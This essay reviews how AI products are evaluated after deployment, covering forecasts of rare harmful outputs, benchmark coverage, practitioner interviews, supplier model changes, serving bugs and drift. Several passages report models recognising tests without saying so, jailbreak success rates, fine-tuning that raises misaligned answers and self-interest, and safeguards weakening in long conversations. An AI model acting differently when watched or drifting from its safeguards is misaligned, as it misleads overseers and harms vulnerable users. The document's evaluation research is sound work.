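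Research on this problem began before deployment simulation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a project led from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces a given bad response. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest one in a sample increases predictably with the sample's size, so the researchers can extrapolate from the queries they tested to a much larger number. They report successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a more efficient way to estimate how likely a model is to produce harmful output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling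 would take too much computing. Williams and colleagues cite Jones and colleagues and the tail-risks paper as ways to extend their own method, so in this case the research was available before the product team needed it.

None of these techniques helps with dangers that arise only from a new model's added capabilities, because old conversations contain no requests for them. Companies still need red teaming to find those dangers. OpenAI describes simulation as a complement to such testing, and still reported results on challenging requests drawn from production in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra.

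### Other laboratories and outside checks

No other laboratory appears to have published forecasts like these together with the outcomes. Anthropic's closest equivalent is evidence from early use by its own staff. The alignment section of one of its system cards covers reports from pilot use, automated monitoring of internal use, and a check on whether the model can recognise transcripts from internal deployment. Anthropic has reason to look beyond standard tests because its models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In June 2026, it reported that Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, voiced it less than its predecessor, but Anthropic found that it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Counting such remarks is therefore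 an unreliable way to measure how often models recognise tests.

When awareness of being tested rose again in Opus 4.8, Anthropic relied on pilot use and on test environments that it believed the model couldn't distinguish from real use. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, doubts that this counts as mitigating the problem, though the results looked good. Pilot conversations are realistic because they come from real users, but a company's staff are hardly typical customers. Igor Ivanov, an independent researcher, has tried to build realistic scheming tests without production data. He says that models couldn't tell his tests from ordinary use. If others can confirm this, his approach would be useful to researchers outside the AI companies.

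Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have repeated its forecasting study. Without OpenAI's logs, outsiders could do so only with public conversations, which gave weaker but still informative forecasts in the team's own trial. Some outside scrutiny has begun. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish a report on evaluations and internal deployment. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions,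 but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

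## Testing a whole product when research tests the model

OpenAI's forecasts were least accurate where its simulated software differed from the real product. Most published studies test the model without the product, yet readers treat a model's score as a sign of how it will behave in a product.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, reject that inference. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

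B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model's weights, S the scaffolding and C the context, meaning who uses the system, for what task and under whose supervision. A test of M can determine B only if S and C stay fixed or make no difference.

They illustrate this with two imaginary assistants for clinicians that run on identical weights. The first passes each question, such as one about a drug interaction, straight to the model and shows its first reply. The second makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medication and allergies, and recommends nothing until it has them. Any test of the weights alone must give both the same score, so a hospital can't use it to find out which one is safer.

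The argument is hard to dispute, but it proves only that scaffolding can change behaviour. How much this matters in practice depends on how large the changes usually are and whether existing tests would detect them.

### What sixteen benchmarks score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders from outside the team examine 11 influential benchmarks, and later five more. The coders looked for eight properties that matter when people work with a system, such as whether the benchmark tests how a model handles vague requests or whether it remembers what a user has told it. They scored each property 0 if the benchmark didn't cover it, 1 if it covered it partly or incidentally, and 2 if it measured it explicitly. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores before resolving their disagreements.

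All 16 benchmarks scored 0 for verification support, which means helping the user check an answer, such as by stating uncertainty or citing sources. Many of them measure whether an answer is right, but a doctor or lawyer who doesn't know the right answer also needs a way to judge the model's. τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools and follow set policies, was the only benchmark to score above 0 for user control over how a model reaches its answer, with a score of 1.

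Using data from real people didn't make a test much more like real use. Chatbot Arena, where people hold conversations and vote on the replies, scored 4 out of 16. Arena-Hard, which takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, scored 1. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but grades a single reply to each task against a checklist, and it scored 2. Four benchmarks designed around interaction scored 6 to 8, but they mostly measure different things. For example, CURATe tests whether a model remembers safety-critical facts about a user, and Rifts tests whether it asks for clarification when it should.

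The zeros for verification support are slightly less clear-cut than they look. One coder gave a 1 to HELM, a broad suite of tests, for its measures of explanation, and the team generally resolved disagreements in favour of the stricter reading, which makes a finding that something is missing more likely. Three of the eight properties come from the team's own earlier research, though verification support doesn't. Sixteen benchmarks are a small selection, and most were never meant to test a product. Still, they include some of the best-known tests in the field, and a high score on any of them doesn't show whether users can catch the model's mistakes.

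### One set of instructions, three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues then tested how much scaffolding matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout the same 15 questions on medicine, law and technology, 12 of which left out information needed for a good answer. Each model answered every question under four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. The first prompt set up a plain chatbot. The other three told the model to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its uncertainty and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Two coders scored the transcripts without knowing which system prompt had produced them.

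| Model | Plain chatbot | Clarify first | Propose a plan | Support checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

*Average score for verification support, from 0 to 2, on the 12 incomplete questions.*

The instructions to support checking raised Claude's score to the maximum on all 12 questions and had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. Llama scored highest as a plain chatbot, though the differences between its setups could be due to chance (p = 0.063). A deployer who wrote these instructions for Claude and then switched to GPT-4o to save money could lose all the benefit, even with the instructions unchanged.

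The test varied only one part of the scaffolding, the system prompt, and not retrieval, memory, tools or the interface. Each average rests on only 12 replies. Nobody used the answers, so the scores measure whether a reply offered ways to check it, not whether people caught more errors. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout are also older than Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may follow system prompts more closely. The paper also prints a sample conversation, separate from the test, in which GPT-4o does list its assumptions and ways to verify its advice. That makes the complete lack of effect on GPT-4o in the test look odd, and researchers should repeat the test with differently worded prompts.

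### Whether model scores predict products on average

A model's score could still be a useful guide to the products built on it, even if it can't determine how any one of them behaves. Suppose many companies build products on many models, and let B be some measure of behaviour, such as the error rate. The variation among products then splits into two parts:

Var(B) = Var(E[B | M]) + E[Var(B | M)].

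The variation in error rates among products consists of the variation between the models' averages and the variation among products that share a model. A test of the model alone can explain at most the first part. In an invented example, if the models' average error rates have a standard deviation of 6 points and the error rates of products on the same model have a standard deviation of 3, the model accounts for 36/(36 + 9), or 80%, of the variation. If the second standard deviation is 12 points instead, the model accounts for only 20%.

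The same calculation on the averages from the stress test gives about 49% for asking for clarification, 20% for user control and 18% for verification support. These figures probably understate how well model scores predict the behaviour of ordinary products, because the team chose system prompts that would change exactly these behaviours. But real products also differ in their tools, documents and users, which could make model scores less predictive. Measuring the share properly would require running the same test on many products and several models, which no one has done yet.

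Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that a model-level score gives at most an upper bound on how well a deployed system will do. Their own results contradict this. Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot and 2.00 with better instructions, so a low score for the model doesn't rule out a good product.

An average is also more useful to a laboratory whose model will go into thousands of products than to a hospital that buys a single product and needs to know about that one. Deployers seem to treat model scores accordingly. Several of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed used leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, but none reported running a comprehensive benchmark suite on a product. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed tried the most powerful models they could get and picked one by its results on their own task. Some found that a newer model broke prompts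 and workflows designed around the old one, and kept both models running.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a system meets the company's goals, but not whether its users can tell a good answer from a bad one. Companies that measure their products directly may therefore still need research benchmarks. Interviews with product teams give some idea of what else companies measure.

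### How product teams evaluate

Van der Maden and colleagues spoke to 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Their employers ranged in size from fewer than five people to more than 500, and worked in fields including healthcare, law and education. Most built on models they accessed through an API. The researchers identified ten practices.

| Practice | Interviewees |
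|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Feedback from users | 17 |
| Continuing work with subject experts | 15 |
| Automated tests | 13 |
| Turning vague aims into specific criteria | 14 |
| Choosing practical metrics | 14 |
| Making ad hoc tests reusable | 11 |
| Getting colleagues to agree on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Documenting methods for later projects | 6 |
| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |

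The last three concern office politics and paperwork, which papers on evaluation rarely mention. At one company, designers, product managers and engineers discovered in a meeting that they had been talking about different things. They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's documents support an answer, partly because people objected to it least.

One engineer described public benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for his company's needs. Thirteen interviewees had tried automated tests, but none had found any as reliable as they wanted. Users' clicks were often uninformative too. An answer to a legal research question can go wrong in several specific ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which. When a team working on a voice assistant for cars watched people use it, the engineers saw it do something only roughly related to the request and called it a bug, but the user was delighted.

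Teams at large companies report similar difficulties. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people on product teams at Microsoft, then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees. They received 332 responses, 182 of them about software components that use language models. Of the respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, 52.0% said that complex prompts involve too many variables to test with confidence, 49.7% saw a large gap between offline metrics and metrics from real use, and 46.5% said that teams choose metrics ad hoc. Fewer than 3% of the people contacted responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Van der Maden and colleagues misreport the 76.6% figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing.

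The Microsoft teams also tended to test models and prompts more than whole products. One interviewee said this wasn't enough for his team's product, in which another program does some of the work and feeds its results into the next prompt. The available tools could evaluate a single call to the model but not this exchange. Microsoft built a system for automated end-to-end tests for such cases. In the survey, 38.2% of respondents had tried end-to-end testing, and nearly all of them found it useful.

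In Pan and colleagues' later survey of AI agents, human review was still the most common evaluation method. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question, 74% relied on it, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. The respondents weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the 74% figure could be off by about 15 points either way. In the interviews, every team that used an AI judge also had people check its results. Typically, an expert reviews the answers that the judge rated with low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest.

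The interviews also explain why so few of the teams had a formal benchmark. Regulated industries have little public data, so experts may spend months collecting and labelling examples. A company that customises its agent for each client would need a new benchmark every time. Teams also discover some mistakes late. If an agent prepares requests for insurance approval, its team learns of an error only when a patient's approval is delayed or money is lost. Coding agents are easier to evaluate because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, and the teams building them could improve their products faster.

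### Criteria that change during grading

Teams that rely on human judgement still have to decide what counts as a good answer. To study how they do this, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built a tool called EvalGen, described in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). A language model reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit. It then writes several possible tests for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions for an AI judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the tests that best match those marks, failing most of the outputs marked bad and few of those marked good.

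Nine industry practitioners tried the tool on a task adapted from a real product. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they kept revising those criteria as they saw more outputs. Even those who had graded some outputs before writing any criteria did this, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully specify the criteria before seeing the model's outputs.

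Nine people and one task are too few to show how common or how large the drift is, but drift can make a team's scores hard to compare over time. If version 1 of a product passes 80% of its tests in March and version 2 passes 75% in June, the product may have become worse, or the graders may have become stricter. If the team has kept the old outputs, it can find out by grading both versions again under the June criteria.

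Academic researchers usually avoid this problem by setting their criteria before the experiment, but those criteria may miss failures that the researchers would have recognised at once if they had read the outputs first.

### Results that nobody can act on

Van der Maden and colleagues sort the difficulties of their 19 interviewees into five challenges. Ten people had trouble getting colleagues to agree on the purpose of an evaluation, 13 had trouble defining what "good" means, 13 didn't know which method to choose, and ten ran into technical or staffing limits. The most common challenge, affecting 17 people, was having results but not knowing how to use them to improve the product. The researchers call this the results-actionability gap.

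Sometimes a test result is too vague to act on. The developers of a training chatbot showed it to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. They hadn't noticed this themselves and took the criticism seriously, but they couldn't tell from it whether to change the wording of the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies.

Precise results can be just as unhelpful. A practitioner at a large software company asked what her team would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness. The best answer she got was that they would monitor the trend, and nobody would say whether a bad score could lead the company to withdraw the product. Another practitioner said a failure might come from six components acting together, and finding the cause meant writing a separate set of tests. Even with only two settings per component, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations to try. Some teams find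 it easier to start over, while others learn of the problem so late that they release the product anyway.

Van der Maden and colleagues present the gap as a new finding, but a 2019 study of machine learning at Microsoft, which they cite, had already found that entangled components make failures hard to trace. They add an account of how this affects teams that can't retrain the model. The 17 interviewees described their own experience, so the count doesn't show how often a team misses a cause that a more careful investigation would have found.

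### Dividing the blame between two parts

Retrieval systems are an example of the problem. They search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's prompt. In *Themes of Building LLM-based Applications for Production*, Mailach, Simon and colleagues (2024) analysed 189 videos in which practitioners discuss their work, and retrieval was the most common topic. Developers have to decide, for instance, how to cut long documents into pieces. If they split an article about Alan Turing, the later pieces may never mention his name, and a search for him will miss them. The speakers had many ideas for improving such systems but no systematic way to measure how much each one improved the answers.

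Suppose a company's assistant answers employees' questions from internal documents and gets 20% of them wrong. The team writes a better prompt. It also simulates perfect retrieval by having someone pick out the right passages by hand for every test question. It then tests all four combinations, with these invented results:

| | Current prompt | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Current retrieval | 20% wrong | 18% wrong |
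| Perfect retrieval | 12% wrong | 6% wrong |

If the team fixes retrieval first, errors fall from 20% to 12%, so the retrieval fix appears to be worth 8 points. If it changes the prompt first, errors fall from 20% to 18%, and fixing retrieval then cuts them to 6%, so the same fix appears to be worth 12. The better prompt is worth 2 points on its own and 6 after the retrieval fix. Both orders remove 14 points in total.

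The simplest explanation is that some questions need both fixes. Out of 100 questions, the assistant gets 20 wrong. Better retrieval alone would correct eight of these, and a better prompt alone would correct two. Four need both fixes, and neither fix helps with the other six. In one of the four, the search may miss a passage containing a rule and an exception, and even with the passage, the model may overlook the exception unless the prompt tells it to look for one. That error can't be attributed to just one of the two parts, since the answer stays wrong until the team fixes both.

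A team that wants a single figure for each part can average over the two orders, which gives retrieval 10 points and the prompt 4. Economists call this average the Shapley value, and it is a fair way to divide credit. But the separate figures are more useful for deciding what to do next. From them, the team can see that it should start with retrieval and that it shouldn't discard the better prompt just because it achieves little on its own.

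The team also needs enough test questions to see these effects. With 200 questions, the better prompt alone would correct about four answers. If a new prompt simply changed four answers at random, each equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. A model whose answers to the same question vary between runs adds more noise.

### Whether informal testing is a stopgap

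Researchers disagree about how to view informal testing. One view is that vibe checks are a stopgap until better methods are available. Nahar and colleagues list manual testing among teams' challenges, calling it labour-intensive and inefficient, and most of the solutions they describe make evaluation more systematic or automatic. An earlier study of text-generating systems, which van der Maden and colleagues cite, similarly described practitioners as in an "in-between phase" of using whatever metrics they could find.

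Van der Maden and colleagues think informal judgement is often necessary. A deployer adapts a general-purpose model to a specific job that public benchmarks don't cover. Users can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is good, and a single score rarely shows what to change. New evaluation tools also take time to learn. One interviewee called vibe checks an "irreplaceable" first step. Another, who worked on a creative writing assistant, ran the same prompts for different characters and marked the results out of ten in a huge spreadsheet, but she still judged each line by whether it sounded like a real person.

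Criteria drift supports their case, because somebody has to read outputs before the team can know what to measure. So does OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, where expert testers felt that something was off and the company released the model anyway. But teams' continued use of vibe checks is weak evidence that the checks work, since people also stick with poor methods when they are short of time. Several interviewees called their own evaluations unscientific. Pan and colleagues found that teams use a quick automatic check when one is available, as in coding, which suggests that the need for informal judgement depends on the task.

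Informal testing also has known weaknesses. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which inexperienced users gave up on potentially good prompts after one failure, and even people familiar with language models drew conclusions from too few outputs. The makers of the training chatbot didn't notice its patronising tone until someone unlike them tried it. Casual use also won't reveal that an error rate has fallen from 20% to 18%.

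The two views are easier to reconcile than they sound, because informal testing is good for discovering what kinds of mistakes a product makes but bad for measuring how often it makes them. Neither side has evidence of how well informal testing predicts problems after release. A company could collect this evidence with little effort by recording its testers' concerns before each launch and comparing them with users' later complaints.

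### Proposed remedies

Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that papers replace a single alignment score with an alignment profile that has six entries: the level at which the paper makes its claim, the evidence about the model, the evidence about interaction, the scaffolding used, the context of use, and the combinations of model, scaffolding and context that the evidence covers. Researchers may write "not measured" for anything they haven't tested. The profile wouldn't stop anyone from overclaiming, as the team admits, but it would take very little effort and would let reviewers see at once when a paper claims a deployed system is safe but has tested only a model.

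Their second proposal is a fixed-scaffold protocol, in which every laboratory tests its models inside the same few scaffolds. The team has designed, but not yet run, a larger study along these lines, in which human participants would use all four versions in random order. It would record whether the final answer meets requirements the user never stated, whether the user or the system catches the mistakes, and how well people's trust matches the system's real accuracy. A standard scaffold would make models easier to compare, but it wouldn't be anyone's product, so deployers would still have to infer how a model behaves in their own. The spread of a model's scores across several scaffolds may be more useful than their average, because deployers who saw a wide spread would know to test their own version carefully.

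Van der Maden and colleagues are sceptical of new frameworks. One of their interviewees complained that the existing ones are all academic and that nobody has tested them in a product. They recommend changing how teams work instead, such as by planning evaluation from the start, logging what each change achieved, and changing one thing at a time. Changing one thing at a time is sensible for a team that has been changing everything at once, but applied strictly, it would fail in the retrieval example. A team that tried the better prompt first would see errors fall by only 2 points. It might well put the old prompt back and never find out that the new one reduces errors by 6 points after the retrieval fix. Testing a few promising changes in combination, as in the table of four results, avoids this but requires more tests.

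Component tests address the gap most directly. For a retrieval system, the team can check whether the search returns the passage that contains the answer, then give the model the right passage and check whether it answers correctly. If the first test fails and the second passes, the team can start with the search. One interviewee's team uses a more general version of this from safety engineering. They list the outcomes they want to prevent, work out the conditions that could lead to them, and turn these into requirements for the product. Each test checks one requirement, so when a test fails, the team knows which requirement the product has broken. The team still has to test the whole product, because it can fail in ways that no requirement covers even when every part meets its own requirements.

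## How deployed systems change after release

A product that passes every test on launch day can behave differently a month later, even if nobody intended it to. Vishwarupe and colleagues express a system's behavior as B = f(M, S, C), a function of the model, the scaffolding and the context. All three can change after release, and so can the software and hardware that run the model. Deployment drift is any such change that alters how the system behaves.

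### Users bring different requests

Statisticians distinguish two ways the world can change from the data a system was built on. Let x be a request and y the right way to handle it. Under covariate shift, the mix of requests p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. Under concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same request now needs a different response. A tax assistant faces covariate shift if more people start asking about inheritance, and concept shift if parliament raises the threshold for inheritance tax, which makes last year's correct answer wrong.

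The growth in requests for personal advice that OpenAI noticed within a year is a case of covariate shift. In an invented example, these requests grow from 2% to 10% of traffic, and the model mishandles 1% of them and 0.1% of all other requests. The overall failure rate rises from 0.118% to 0.19%, though the model treats each request as before. A company that knows the new mix can calculate the new overall rate from its old failure rates for each type of request. It can't do this after concept shift, because staff graded the old answers by a standard that no longer applies. The two shifts can also occur together. For example, a cheerful reply to "I'm quitting my job tomorrow" may suit a joke, but it becomes a poor reply as more of the people who type that sentence are serious.

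Williams and colleagues list other reasons that users' requests change, including world events, the seasons, and new tools that connect to the product. Users also change their own set-ups. Tibo (2025), writing for the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that sessions had stayed about the same length for several weeks while users connected more and more external tools.

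### When the product changes its users

Sometimes the product itself causes the change in its users. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out a theory of this in *Performative Prediction* (2020), well before ChatGPT. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that people produce when a company deploys model θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a data point z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*).

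A stable model is the best model for the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

For example, let θ be how agreeable an assistant is, on a scale from 0 to 10. After each round, the company retrains it to match the average level that users prefer. But people get used to what they have, so users of an assistant at level θ come to prefer 2 + 0.6θ on average. If the company starts at 0, the next versions are at 2, 3.2, 3.92 and 4.35, and they approach 5, where 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5. At that point users prefer, on average, the level they already have. The company could easily conclude that it has discovered what they want, although the same people wanted 2 before the retraining began. If habit had a stronger effect, so that users came to prefer 2 + 1.2θ, the versions would be at 2, 4.4 and 7.3, and the next would reach the top of the scale.

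Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and

ε < γ/β.

ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards, and β limits how quickly the loss's gradient changes. In the example, with squared error loss, the condition is 0.6 < 1.

Real products break several of these assumptions. The theory assumes that the data depend only on the current model, but people remember earlier versions, and restoring an old model doesn't restore their old habits. Later researchers have extended the theory to populations that react gradually. A language model's loss also isn't convex in its weights, and it isn't fixed, because product teams change their reward signals between updates. Nor does the definition require a stable point to be good for anyone. A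 company that retrains often, as Cursor does, would have trouble detecting such a feedback loop by comparing consecutive versions. It could instead keep a random group of users on an old version for months and compare their requests with those of other users, much as Facebook did when it removed its quality signals for some users.

### The supplier changes the model

A deployer also depends on a model that another company maintains. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

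GPT-4 wasn't getting worse, though many people took this as proof that it was. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed them, 70% of its programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March. The first version of the study also asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested composite numbers as well. They found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was doing the arithmetic.

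The 84% for March comes from the revised study, which includes 500 composite numbers. It does not necessarily contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who had left out easy composites, such as those that are even or end in 5. These make up about two-thirds of the composites in that range, so a model that spotted only these and called every other number prime would score about 84%.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mostly from pre-training and change little, from its behaviour, which every round of fine-tuning can alter. They add that a change in behaviour alone can cause problems for deployers. A program that expects bare code will break when the model adds formatting marks, however good the code is.

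Some of the changes were improvements. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of inappropriate questions in March and 5% in June, and the success rate of a well-known trick for bypassing its refusals fell from 78% to 31%. On medical exam questions, its overall accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the new version had corrected some old errors and made new ones.

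These were separately named versions, and a deployer could keep using the March one until OpenAI withdrew it, which at the time happened after a few months. The problem is harder when a model changes under a name that is supposed to refer to a fixed version. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists ways a supplier might change a model in service, including further training, a new system prompt, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

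Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to look for such changes. Some APIs report the log probabilities of the likeliest next tokens (words or pieces of words) along with the answer. The team sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token back. The numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because they depend on what else the server is processing, so the team averages them over several requests from each period and computes

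S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average log probabilities in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times. If few shuffles give an S as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

In trials on small open models, this test detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks of one endpoint (one model as served by one provider) would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking the 100 algebra questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months. At six of the providers, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 endpoint-years, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. The test can't distinguish an update from new hardware or show whether users would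 notice the difference. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them.

Other evidence that models change under a fixed name is more anecdotal. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model's answers changed between June and August under the same identifier. One component of the measured bias halved while a related one did not change, so a single summary score could have hidden the difference. In June the model used its reasoning mode in 59% of runs. When the researchers later requested maximum effort to recover the old behaviour, the model reasoned in every run but wrote only about 80% as much as it had in June.

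*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a date-stamped version of GPT-4o showed a strong effect in eight runs in May and none in eight runs in June. It calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but eight results of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the experiment. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual check of several Claude models, reports that a database function passed every test one day and failed one for safe encoding the next. A single failure may be due to the ordinary randomness of the model's output.

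### Faults in serving

Bugs can make a model worse without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such bugs, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more severely because the system tended to send their follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

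The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The third was in the fast, approximate method the software used to find the most probable candidates for each token. Under certain conditions, this method returned completely wrong ones. A workaround that engineers had added for a different fault in December 2024 happened to mask this bug. In late August they fixed what they believed was the original fault and removed the workaround, and the hidden bug began to affect users.

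Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups of users, but none of them caught the bugs in time. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong, unless the user had reported them.

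A later postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers faults in March and April 2026 that came from the scaffolding rather than the model or the servers. On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to speed it up. Users complained that it felt less intelligent, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude no longer had its reasons for earlier edits. On 16 April, the company added a limit on reply length to the system prompt. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test.

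According to InfoQ (2026), the faults went unnoticed partly because Anthropic's staff were using different builds of the product. InfoQ also reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing straight away. Anthropic's account is consistent with the symptoms she described but doesn't confirm all her claims. Outsiders can rarely measure drift using data from real use, but Laurenzo could because she had the session files.

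OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints in October 2025 and found no single large cause. Tibo reports that some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the team removed that hardware, and that a bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. The team found the hardware problem by modelling how hourly user retention varied with the software version, the hardware and other features of each request, an analysis that required access to OpenAI's servers.

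### Further training can weaken safeguards

Some deployers train a model further on examples from their own field. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that this can weaken a model's safety training even when the new examples are harmless. The same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, so changing them for one task can affect any other. Training data about legal research, for example, doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse dangerous requests.

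*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews the research since then. In one experiment on nine open models, training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 0.07% to 0.68%. The rate rose almost tenfold but stayed below 1%. Many studies report such figures without showing how much results vary between runs of an unchanged model.

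Kaplan therefore first compared each model with itself and, as expected, found no difference. He then trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Harmful advice increased both models' self-interest and willingness to carry out harmful requests far more than correct advice did. The change affected only some kinds of behaviour, so an average over all his questions would have missed it.

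One of the two models reasons before it answers. Its answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, although its internal activity shifted steadily. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the answers shifted steadily too. A company that tests a model with full reasoning and later shortens the reasoning to save time or money could expose a problem that its tests missed. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort in March 2026 to make it faster, though nothing suggests that this exposed such a problem.

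The models were small, and Kaplan induced the drift on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes harm. Many deployers also don't face the risks of fine-tuning, because they rely on prompts alone.

### Behaviour shifts within a long conversation

Drift can also happen within a single session. In *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement from August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

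Each reply a model gives depends on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a small error in one becomes part of the input for the next. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, given either in one complete message or spread over several. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces, mainly because the models became less consistent. Their best answers did not get much worse.

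That study measured ability rather than safety. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies persona drift, in which a model gradually stops behaving like the assistant it was trained to be. In simulated conversations, open models stayed close to their usual persona during coding work but drifted from it in emotional, therapy-like conversations and in discussions about their own nature. If real conversations follow the same pattern, the drift is worst for the users most vulnerable to it.

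Kaplan also cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 in long conversations twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed, so a developer who had measured the effect of long conversations before the change would have had to measure it again.

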